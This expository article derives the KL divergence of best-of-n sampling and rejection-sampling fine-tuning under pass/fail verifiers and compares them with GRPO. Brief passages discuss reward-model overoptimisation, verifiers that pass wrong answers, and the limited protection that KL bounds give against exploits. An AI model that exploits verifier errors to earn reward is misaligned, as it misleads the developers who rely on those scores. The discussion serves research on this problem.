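# Best-of-n sampling and rejection-sampling fine-tuning under pass/fail rewards: their KL divergence from the starting model and how they compare with reinforcement learning

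## What are these methods, and why measure their distance from the starting model?

Best-of-n sampling and rejection-sampling fine-tuning improve a language model's answers using a program that marks each answer right or wrong. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same question and the user keeps one that the program passes. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers collect many passing answers and train the model on them, so that it passes more often at the first attempt. Both are alternatives to reinforcement learning, the usual way to train models on tasks with checkable answers. All three methods change how probable each answer is. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and they compare methods partly by how much divergence each produces for a given gain in correct answers.

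### Answers, verifiers and pass rates

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for a fixed prompt x, a model is a probability distribution over complete answers, and π(y|x) is the probability of answer y. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this distribution a policy. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the model before any selection or training.

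A *verifier*, v, is a program that scores an answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, used a typical verifier for arithmetic puzzles, a script that finds the final integer in the model's answer and compares it with the known solution. Such a script doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess also passes.

The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one answer from the reference model passes on a given prompt. It is the sum of π_ref(y|x) over all answers with v = 1, and it differs from prompt to prompt. The running example here is a single prompt with a pass rate of 0.1. The probability that at least one of k answers passes, which researchers call *pass@k*, is 1 − 0.9^k for this prompt. That is 65% for ten answers, 81% for 16 and 99% for 44.

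### Four procedures

*Best-of-n* needs no training. It draws n independent answers from the reference model, scores them all and returns one with the highest reward, breaking ties at random. With a pass/fail verifier, it returns a random passing answer if there is one and a random failing answer otherwise. With n = 16, the success rate on the running example rises from 10% to 81%.

*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT) also starts by sampling many answers from the reference model, using a set of training prompts. Developers discard the failures and train on the rest by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the weights to make the kept answers more probable. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to each school mathematics question. They removed those with a wrong result or a wrong calculation,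 then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per question, of which only 5.25 were distinct. In the running example, 100 draws would leave about ten passing answers before duplicates were removed.

*Expert iteration* is RFT in a loop, where the model trained in each round supplies the samples for the next. Implementations differ in which weights they train. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, restarted from the original model each round and trained it on the newest data to avoid overfitting, while Chaudhry continued from the weights of the previous round. Zelikman and colleagues found that progress stopped because questions the model never solved contributed no data. To fix this, they showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and deleted the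 hint before training.

*GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works as follows:

1. Draw a group of answers to the same prompt from the current model and score each one.
2. Subtract the group's average reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Change the weights so that answers with a positive result become more probable and answers with a negative result less so.
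4. Repeat with fresh samples.

Suppose one answer in a group of eight passes. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing answer gets a weight of 2.65 and each failing answer gets −0.38. GRPO therefore learns from failing answers, which RFT discards. But if every answer in a group fails, the rewards are all equal and the group gives no training signal. In the running example, this happens to 43% of groups of eight and about 0.1% of groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

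Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed expert iteration, the oldest of these ideas, for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow tree search, the "expert", chose moves; a neural network, the "apprentice", learned to imitate them; and the improved network then guided the next search. In the language-model version, sampling and filtering replace the search. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used best-of-n in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to see how summaries changed as they selected more strongly for a given score. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied it in *WebGPT*, with n = 4, 16 and 64, to a model that answers questions by browsing the web, and their best system relied on it. In both projects the score came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. STaR brought the loop of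 sampling, filtering and training to written reasoning in 2022, with expert iteration as an acknowledged inspiration, and Yuan and colleagues introduced the name RFT in 2023.

Best-of-n requires extra sampling on every query. A pass/fail verifier reduces this somewhat, because the user can stop at the first pass without changing the distribution of the answer returned. With n = 16, stopping early cuts the average in the running example from 16 draws to about eight. The other three methods use their extra compute during training and then need only one answer per query, which is why Yuan and colleagues preferred fine-tuning for models that serve users online. In Chaudhry's experiment, RFT used 192 samples for each of 100 prompts, or 19,200 in all, and GRPO drew the same number over 300 training steps. Best-of-16 without early stopping would use that many samples in 1,200 queries. This comparison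 somewhat understates the compute needed for training because it leaves out the weight updates, which can be substantial. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning.

The methods also differ in the kind of verifier they can use. A verifier that compares answers with a known solution can't check answers to a question nobody has solved yet, and users mostly ask questions of that kind. Best-of-n at the time of use therefore needs a checker that works without an answer key, such as software tests or a proof checker. RFT, expert iteration and GRPO need the key only for the training questions.

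### KL divergence

For two distributions q and π over the same answers, the KL divergence is the average, under q, of the logarithm of their ratio:

KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y)/π(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, which gives −KL(q‖π) = Σ q·log(π/q) ≤ Σ (π − q) ≤ 0, where the sums are over the answers that q can produce.

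KL divergence is not symmetric, and the running example shows by how much. Suppose that a tuned model q passes half the time instead of a tenth of the time, and that the relative probabilities within the passing answers, and within the failing ones, have not changed. The calculation then has only two outcomes, pass and fail:

- KL(q‖π_ref) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51 nats
- KL(π_ref‖q) = 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

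The gap can be much wider. If the tuned model never failed, KL(q‖π_ref) would be log 10, about 2.30 nats, but KL(π_ref‖q) would be infinite, because the reference model often gives failing answers and the tuned model never would. In general, KL(q‖π_ref) is large when the tuned model often gives answers that are rare under the reference model, and KL(π_ref‖q) is large when the tuned model almost never gives answers that are common under the reference model.

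When a policy π is fitted to a target distribution t, KL(t‖π) is the *forward* KL and KL(π‖t) is the *reverse* KL. The penalty in reinforcement learning is KL(π‖π_ref), but some studies of drift report KL(π_ref‖π), so readers need to know the order of the arguments to interpret a figure in nats.

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, they draw answers from the trained model and add up the trained model's log-probability minus the reference model's for each token. A single sample can give a negative value, although the true divergence cannot be negative. *DeepSeekMath* avoids this by averaging w − log w − 1, where w is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's. This quantity is never negative and is correct on average.

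### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for a policy q with a high pass rate and a small distance from the reference model. For a single prompt it maximises

J(q) = E_q[v] − β · KL(q‖π_ref)

where E_q[v] is the probability that an answer from q passes, and β > 0 sets the price of each nat. If q can be any distribution at all, there is exactly one best choice, the *KL-regularised optimum*:

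π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(v(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With a pass/fail verifier, Z = (1 − p) + p·exp(1/β).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take any q and write out its divergence from π_β:

KL(q‖π_β) = KL(q‖π_ref) − E_q[v]/β + log Z = log Z − J(q)/β

Rearranging gives J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖π_β). The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals π_β. So π_β is the only distribution that maximizes J, and the maximum value is β·log Z.

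The same identity also applies in practice, where a network of limited size cannot represent every distribution. Among the policies it can represent, the one with the highest J has the smallest reverse KL to π_β, so training with a KL penalty is a way of fitting the model to π_β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(v/β) as the evidence and π_β as the posterior.

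In the running example, the optimum multiplies the odds of passing, which start at 1 to 9, by exp(1/β). At β = 0.455 the factor is 9, so the odds become even and the optimum passes half the time. This is the tuned model from the KL calculation above, and its score is 0.5 − 0.455 × 0.51, or about 0.27. The starting model scores 0.1. A model that always passed would score at best 1 − 0.455 × 2.30, or about −0.05, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. Lowering β to 0.147 raises the optimum's pass rate to 99%.

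Two answers with the same reward keep their relative odds, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number. If one correct solution was three times as probable as another before training, it still is at the optimum, for every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) takes this ideal case as its baseline. There, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty moves probability from failing to passing answers without changing the relative odds within either group.

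Without the penalty this no longer holds, because at β = 0 every policy that always passes earns the full reward of 1. As Dymetman points out, a model that always gives the same correct answer then scores the same as a model that keeps all its variety. A very small penalty breaks the tie. As β shrinks towards zero, π_β approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference model conditioned on passing the verifier.

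### Reasons for a penalty, and for measuring without one

One reason for the penalty is that rewards contain errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to judge the results. As the policies moved away from the starting model, their summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The reward model had been trained only on summaries that resembled those of the earlier models, and it was unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Verifiers can also make mistakes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model judge that passes a wrong answer because of its formatting.

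A small KL divergence gives only limited protection against exploits of the verifier. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a bound on the divergence guarantees that exploits stay rare only if they were already rare in the reference model and the bound is tight. The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it does not distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that the verifier passes.

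The other argument for staying close to the starting model is that doing so may preserve abilities the reward does not measure. A verifier for arithmetic, for example, does not check whether the model can still write code. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models on new tasks and then tested them on unrelated ones. The divergence KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task alone, predicted how much the models forgot. A curve in KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with images of digits, and 71% in language models. They also worked out which training labels for the toy problem would give perfect accuracy at the smallest possible divergence. A network trained on those labels forgot less than any other they tried, which suggests that the link is not a coincidence. Still, KL divergence looks like a useful but rough warning sign for lost abilities,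 since *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, with cases where a larger divergence came with less forgetting.

The penalty also slows training and limits what the model can learn. Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models left it out for tasks with rule-based rewards, and Chaudhry also set it to zero. A model trained without the penalty still drifts, and measuring that drift is useful because KL divergence puts different methods on a common scale. Researchers routinely plot reward against it to see which method gains the most reward with the least drift. For best-of-n, many of them calculated the KL divergence with the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed is only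 an upper bound.

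## Where does log n − (n−1)/n come from, and when is it accurate?

The formula comes from tracking an answer's rank instead of its text. Each answer has a quantile u between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a new answer from the reference model earns a lower reward. For example, an answer at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the reference model's answers. If rewards never tie and every answer has negligible probability, then u identifies the answer, and u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for answers sampled from the reference model.

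### The derivation

Best-of-n draws n of these quantiles and keeps the largest. The KL divergence follows in four steps:

1. The largest of n independent quantiles is below u only if all of them are, which has probability u^n.
2. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·u^(n−1). The reference density is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u.
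3. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor under best-of-n:

   KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du

4. The function u^n·log u − u^n/n has n·u^(n−1)·log u as its derivative. It falls from 0 at u = 0 to −1/n at u = 1, so the last integral is −1/n and KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives a toy model for which every step is exact. The model's answers are numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and larger numbers get higher rewards.

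With n = 4, best-of-n makes the very best answers four times as probable and the median answer half as probable. These changes depend on the order of the rewards, not their size, so the KL divergence can be calculated from n alone, without knowing anything about the model, the prompt or the reward.

| n | log n | log n − (n−1)/n | Average quantile of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.800 |
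| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 0.985 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 4.55 | 0.996 |

The log n column is the divergence of a procedure stricter than best-of-n, one that always returns a random answer from the top 1/n of the distribution. With n = 16, best-of-n returns an answer from outside the top sixteenth 36% of the time, and its divergence is almost one nat lower.

### From a footnote to a standard axis

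Stiennon and colleagues stated the formula as an equality in a 2020 footnote, without deriving it. They used it to compare best-of-n with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm they trained with. At the same average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was further from the starting model.

Two years later, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao explained the mathematics in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. They did state a condition, that no single answer has positive probability (the distribution has no "point masses"). They also pointed out that the divergence grows slowly with n. In their projects, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, and best-of-n would need n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

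In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n with n = 60,000. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and measured how the large model's score changed as they optimised against the small ones. For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence from the formula. They found that the large model's score followed d·(α − β·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. They chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it on the run with n = 60,000.

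In their plots, reinforcement learning had a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. They warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, since a policy can move away from the starting model without affecting the reward. Several later papers on reward models and alignment also used the formula as an equality.

The condition in OpenAI's note never strictly holds for a language model, because the model's answers are finite strings of tokens and each one it can produce has positive probability. The condition also doesn't rule out ties, which a pass/fail verifier produces constantly. Whether the formula is useful therefore depends on how large its error is.

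### The exact distribution and the upper bound

Beirami and colleagues worked out what best-of-n does to answers with real, unequal probabilities. Arrange the answers from lowest to highest reward along a line from 0 to 1, and give each an interval as wide as its probability. Drawing from the reference model is then the same as picking a random point on the line. Best-of-n picks n points and returns the answer whose interval contains the rightmost one. If an answer's interval runs from a to b, this happens with probability

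π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = b^n − a^n

One of their examples has three answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-4 changes these to 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344. The true KL divergence is 0.45 nats, while log n − (n−1)/n gives 0.64.

To prove that the formula is never too low, they compared the two calculations one interval at a time. An answer's true contribution to the KL divergence is (b^n − a^n)·log((b^n − a^n)/(b − a)). The formula instead integrates n·v^(n−1)·log(n·v^(n−1)) from a to b. The second quantity minus the first is

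(b^n − a^n) · D(a, b)

where D(a, b) is the KL divergence from a uniform density on the interval to one proportional to v^(n−1), that is, the average log ratio taken under the second density. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the formula's contribution is at least as large as the true one for every answer, and so is the total.

Each interval holds only one answer, but the derivation treats it as a continuum of different answers and so counts a nonexistent shift towards the better ones. In the three-answer example, the middle answer fills 60% of the line and causes 0.184 of the 0.191 nats of total error.

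Their simplest example is a fair coin. The model has two answers, each with probability one half, and one has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2^−n. The exact divergence is

KL = log 2 − h(2^−n), where h(x) = −x·log x − (1−x)·log(1−x)

When the starting model gives the better of two answers half the time, the actual KL divergence is 0.46 nats at n = 4 and 0.69 at n = 16, and it never exceeds log 2. Once best-of-n returns the better answer almost every time, more draws barely change the output distribution. The formula log n − (n−1)/n keeps rising, to 3.17 nats at n = 64 and 4.55 at n = 256.

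The bound also extends to blockwise best-of-n, which samples n continuations of a fixed length, appends the best one and repeats. Its KL divergence is at most the formula's value times the expected number of blocks. For example, with n = 4 and four blocks, the divergence is at most about 2.5 nats.

### How large the error can be

Beirami and colleagues bounded the error from both sides. If no answer has probability above δ, and rewards do not tie, the formula is too high by at most

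2n(n−1)·δ

A sharper version of the bound replaces δ with the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers, which is the chance that two independent draws give the same answer. The bound is then four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws. So the formula is close to exact if a batch of samples almost never contains duplicates.

Long answers often meet this condition. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If no answer is more probable than that, the error at n = 256 is below 0.00003 nats. At n = 60,000, the bound rises to about 1.5 nats, which is too loose to guarantee much.

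The second result concerns prompts where the best answer has a substantial probability ε. As n grows, best-of-n returns that answer almost every time, and the divergence levels off at log(1/ε). The formula keeps growing like log n − 1, so its error grows without limit, roughly as log(nε) once nε is large. With ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats, but the true value is at most 4.61.

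These errors all favour reinforcement learning in the published comparisons. Beirami and colleagues point out that a plot using the formula places best-of-n too far to the right, so its true curve of reward against KL is at least as good as the one shown. Gao and colleagues' finding that best-of-n uses less KL than reinforcement learning therefore still holds after the correction. Their fitted curves would probably change little, because they used open-ended instructions, where most answers are long and individually improbable.

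The correction matters more when researchers use KL to limit how much a policy can gain. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), which treats the formula as a bound, gives one such limit. For a reward between 0 and R, the average reward can rise by at most R·√(KL/2). In the coin example with rewards of 0 and 1, the average rises from 0.5 to almost 1 at n = 16. The exact KL divergence gives a limit of 0.59, fairly close to the true gain of 0.5, while the formula gives an almost uninformative limit of 0.96.

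### An estimator, and two conjectures

Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so the exact distribution is of little direct use in practice. Beirami and colleagues proposed an estimate that needs only the reference model's probability for the answer that best-of-n returned. They began with a tighter bound, which treats the highest-reward answer exactly and all the others as a continuum. If the highest-reward answer has probability ε, the bound is

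d_n(ε) = (1−ε)^n · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1−ε)^n ] · log( [ 1 − (1−ε)^n ] / ε )

This reduces to log n − (n−1)/n when nε is tiny and approaches log(1/ε) when nε is large. A user usually doesn't know the probability of the best possible answer, so the estimator uses the probability of the returned answer instead. The estimate never exceeds the value from the old formula, log n − (n−1)/n. In the three-answer example with n = 4, the estimate averages 0.49 nats, while the true value is 0.45 and the formula gives 0.64.

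Beirami and colleagues first tested the estimator on artificial distributions. With L equally probable answers, the true divergence levels off once n reaches about L, and the estimator follows it. In a harder case with 200 answers, the three best had probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1. The divergence rose in steps, levelling off each time until n was large enough for the samples to include the next better answer. The estimator's average followed these steps, but the formula reproduced none of them. Single estimates can vary widely in such cases, because the returned answer may be common in one batch and very rare in the next.

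They also tested Google's Gemma 2 9B on four prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. One reward was the model's own log-probability for the answer, and another favoured short answers. For prompts with little room for variation, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. The estimator gave a much lower value than the formula, very close to the tighter bound.

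This demonstrates the problem more than it tests how common the problem is. Beirami and colleagues describe the four prompts as cherry-picked, and rewarding an answer for being probable makes the best answer as probable as possible, which is when the formula is least accurate.

They conjectured that the estimator, averaged over answers from best-of-n, is never below the true KL divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical cases agreed, but they had no proof, and Beirami and colleagues still listed it as a conjecture in the version published in July 2025. It is true, and the proof of the upper bound already contains most of what is needed:

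- For an answer with interval a to b, the formula's true error is (b^n − a^n)·D(a, b).
- If best-of-n returns that answer, the estimator lowers the formula by [1 − (1−ε)^n]·D(1−ε, 1), where ε = b − a. This is the correction for an interval of the same width at the top of the line.
- Moving an interval of fixed width upwards makes v^(n−1) relatively flatter across it, and so brings it closer to uniform. D is therefore smallest at the top, and D(1−ε, 1) ≤ D(a, b).
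- The factor in square brackets is at most 1. Since best-of-n returns the answer with probability b^n − a^n, the average correction is no larger than the true error.

A second conjecture was that no reference model gives best-of-n a higher win rate at the same KL divergence than the ideal case, where no answers tie and no single answer is probable. The win rate is the probability that the best-of-n answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model, with a tie counted as half a win. In the ideal case, it is n/(n+1).

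A small example shows that this is false. Suppose the worst answer has probability 0.25, ten better answers have probability 0.075 each, and n = 2. The exact distribution has a KL divergence of 0.180 nats and a win rate of 0.663, while the ideal curve's win rate at 0.180 nats is only 0.661. Combining the worst answers into one lowers the win rate, but it lowers the divergence by more than enough to compensate. The violation is too small to matter much in practice.

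### A second proof, which allows ties

The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that there are finitely many possible answers and that each has a different reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, removed both restrictions with the data-processing inequality. Under this inequality, applying the same operation, even a random one, to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions.

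Mroueh starts with n independent draws from an exponential distribution. The KL divergence between the largest draw and a single draw is exactly log n − (n−1)/n, by the same integral as before after substituting u = 1 − e^(−x). Two operations then turn these draws into answers:

1. A non-decreasing function converts an exponential draw into a reward with the right distribution. Because it preserves order, it also converts the largest draw into the largest reward.
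2. A random choice converts the reward into an answer that earns it, using the reference model's relative probabilities.

Neither step can increase the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound. It is exact if both steps are reversible, which requires that rewards have a continuous range and that no two answers have the same reward.

The argument works for many other measures of distance too. Total variation, for example, is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. Mroueh's bounds include the following:

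| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | Value at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_ref) | log n − (n−1)/n | 1.84 |
| KL(π_ref‖π⁽ⁿ⁾) | n − 1 − log n | 12.23 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.78 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 7.26 |

The order of the arguments matters. In the coin example, KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_ref) never exceeds 0.693 nats, but KL(π_ref‖π⁽ⁿ⁾) is 4.85 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases, because best-of-n returns the worse answer less and less often.

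Mroueh's second step also shows how ties affect the divergence. When best-of-n breaks ties at random, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the group behaves like a single answer with their combined probability. In the error bound 2n(n−1)δ, δ must then be the probability of the largest tied group. A pass/fail verifier creates two groups, and at least one has probability one half or more. If half of a model's answers pass, it can therefore have the same KL divergence as the coin, even if it never writes the same answer twice.

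## What is the exact KL divergence when the reward is only pass or fail?

Under a pass/fail reward, all passing answers tie and all failing answers tie, so the exact KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n and the pass rate p. It is often far below log n − (n−1)/n, and it never exceeds log(1/p). It follows by a short calculation from the underlying distribution, which has been published. Some of the theory still excludes such ties. For part of their analysis, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (October 2026) assume that two independent samples never have the same reward.

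### How best-of-n changes the distribution

Best-of-n fails only if all n draws fail, which has probability (1−p)^n. Its success rate is therefore

q = 1 − (1−p)^n

Random tie-breaking leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, so a returned answer that passes is a sample from the filtered model. Best-of-n therefore multiplies all passing answers by one constant and all failing answers by another:

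- π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = π_ref(y) · q/p, if y passes
- π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = π_ref(y) · (1−p)^(n−1), if y fails

In the running example, where p = 0.1, best-of-16 makes every passing answer 8.1 times as probable and every failing answer about a fifth as probable.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, used these two expressions to train models for best-of-n use. They took them from a more general result by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, which covers any reward. If a is the probability that a fresh answer scores strictly lower than y, and b the probability that it scores no higher, then

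π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = π_ref(y) · b^(n−1) · [ 1 + (a/b) + … + (a/b)^(n−1) ]

A passing answer has a = 1−p and b = 1, and a failing one has a = 0 and b = 1−p, which gives the two constants above. Sessa and colleagues assume that no two answers have the same reward, and suggest breaking ties with a fixed ordering. The formula also holds for ties broken at random, because a tied group then behaves like a single answer. A fixed ordering, such as alphabetical order, would change the relative probabilities of the passing answers.

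### The divergence and its ceiling

The ratio of the new probability to the old one takes only two values, so the average of its logarithm has two terms:

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_ref) = q·log(q/p) + (1−p)^n·(n−1)·log(1−p)

At p = 0.5, the divergence equals log 2 − h(2^−n), the value for the coin example of Beirami and colleagues. Since q is at most 1, the log ratio for any answer is at most log(1/p), and so is the divergence, which is the average log ratio. As n grows, the divergence approaches log(1/p), the divergence of the filtered model.

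| Pass rate p | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 | Ceiling log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.42 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 3.98 | 4.61 |
| General formula | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 4.55 | none |

The KL divergence stays small on an easy prompt because most of the reference model's answers already pass. On a hard prompt its upper limit is high, but best-of-n needs many draws to get near it. With a pass rate of p = 0.01, 16 draws usually contain no pass, and best-of-n then returns a failing answer from the reference model.

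As in the coin example, the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π⁽ⁿ⁾), grows without bound as n increases. It equals p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·(n−1)·log(1/(1−p)). In the running example, this is 1.21 nats at n = 16 and 5.74 at n = 64, both still far below Mroueh's general bounds of 12.23 and 58.84.

### Why the general formula is too high

Write U for the general formula, log n − (n−1)/n. It treats every answer as having its own rank, and so it includes two shifts that random tie-breaking doesn't produce. One is a shift towards better failures when the whole batch fails. The other is a shift towards better passes when several draws pass. Integrating over the failing and passing parts of the quantile line separately gives the size of each error:

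- from the failing answers: (1−p)^n · U
- from the passing answers: q·U − KL

The two add up to the whole gap, U − KL. Which one dominates depends on np, the expected number of passes in a batch.

When np is small, most batches fail completely, and nearly all of the error comes from the failing answers. At p = 0.01 and n = 16, they account for practically all of the 1.56-nat error. The exact divergence is also close to q·U when np is small, because a batch rarely contains two passes to choose between. In this example, the two match to three decimal places.

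When np is large, almost every batch contains several passes. The formula then overestimates the KL divergence because it includes the effect of preferring some passes over others, even though a pass/fail reward scores them all the same. The overestimate is 0.88 nats at p = 0.1 and n = 64, and it keeps growing roughly as log(np) − 1.

Between these extremes, the exact divergence is closer to the formula's value but still below it. For n = 16, it peaks at 1.50 nats at a pass rate of about 0.15, while the formula gives 1.84. A plot that uses the general formula therefore puts best-of-16 at 1.84 nats on every prompt, although the true value can be anywhere from 0 to 1.50.

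### A limit on how much any answer can gain

The KL divergence is an average, so it could in principle hide a large increase for a few rare answers. With a pass/fail verifier it doesn't. The factor for passing answers is

q/p = 1 + (1−p) + (1−p)² + … + (1−p)^(n−1)

The factor is a sum of n terms, each at most 1, so it is at most n. It is also at most 1/p, because q is at most 1. Failing answers never become more likely, so no answer becomes more than min(n, 1/p) times as likely.

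The first half of this bound holds for any reward, because Sessa and colleagues show that the sum in their formula lies between 1 and n, and b^(n−1) is at most 1. Mroueh's bound on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL, gives the same factor of n in the limit where the divergence depends only on the largest ratio. The 1/p bound applies only when passes are tied.

The bound also applies to any category of answer. Suppose one answer in a million from the reference model is written in Latin. With p = 0.1, best-of-n returns a Latin answer at most once in 100,000 queries, however large n is. The bound also covers wrong answers that the verifier passes, provided p counts them as passes.

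### Choosing among the passing answers

Users often prefer one passing answer to another. They may want the shortest proof or the fastest program. Selecting answers by such a preference leaves the success rate at q but increases the KL divergence.

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total is the pass/fail divergence given above, plus the divergence within each group weighted by how often best-of-n returns an answer from that group. Random tie-breaking makes the within-group terms zero. Dymetman proves that, among models that always pass, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model, so one that also favours short passes must be further away.

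The increase is easy to calculate for a rule that returns the shortest passing answer, or a random failing one if nothing passes. If no two passing answers tie on length and each is individually improbable, the divergence is exactly

KL = q · ( log n − (n−1)/n )

In the running example, this raises the divergence from 1.42 to 1.50 nats at n = 16, and from 2.29 to 3.17 at n = 64. The ceiling of log(1/p) disappears, because larger batches keep producing shorter passes. The limit on how much more likely any one answer can become also rises from min(n, 1/p) to n, so at n = 64 the shortest passes become almost 64 times as likely instead of ten times. Real answers do tie on length, so q·U is an upper limit for this rule and for any other fixed ranking of the passes.

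Removing duplicates before choosing also adds to the divergence, even without any ranking, because it shifts the choice towards rare answers. Suppose a batch contains nine copies of a common solution and one rare solution. A random choice among the ten draws returns the rare solution 10% of the time, but a random choice between the two distinct texts returns it 50% of the time.

### What the published estimator returns

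The estimator d_n(ε) of Beirami and colleagues uses the probability of the returned answer. With a pass/fail verifier, it would need the combined probability of all tied answers, which is almost impossible to infer from the probability of one text. A long text has a tiny probability, so the estimator gives nearly the same value as the general formula. In the running example with n = 16, it gives 1.84 nats instead of 1.42.

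Using the pass rate instead removes only part of the error. Setting ε = p in their expression gives

d_n(p) = KL + (1−p)^n · ( log n − (n−1)/n )

The expression now counts the passes as a single answer but still treats the failures as ranked, so its excess over the exact value comes from the failing answers. At p = 0.1 it gives 1.76 nats for n = 16 and 2.29 for n = 64, and the n = 64 value is correct to two decimal places. At p = 0.01 and n = 16, it gives 1.83 when the true value is 0.27. If the pass rate is known, the exact formula avoids this error.

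### Sampling until the first pass

Instead of fixing n, a user can keep drawing until an answer passes. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure, which they call rewind-and-repeat, for rewards that must reach some threshold. The returned answer comes from the filtered model, so every passing answer becomes exactly 1/p times as likely and

KL = log(1/p)

In two examples with graded rewards, best-of-n achieved a higher win rate than rewind-and-repeat at the same divergence. With a pass/fail verifier, rewind-and-repeat is the limit of best-of-n as n grows. Rewind-and-repeat needs 1/p draws on average, or ten in the running example, and it never stops if the model cannot pass.

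The number of draws also provides an estimate of the divergence. If the first pass comes on draw M, the estimate is the harmonic number

H_(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1)

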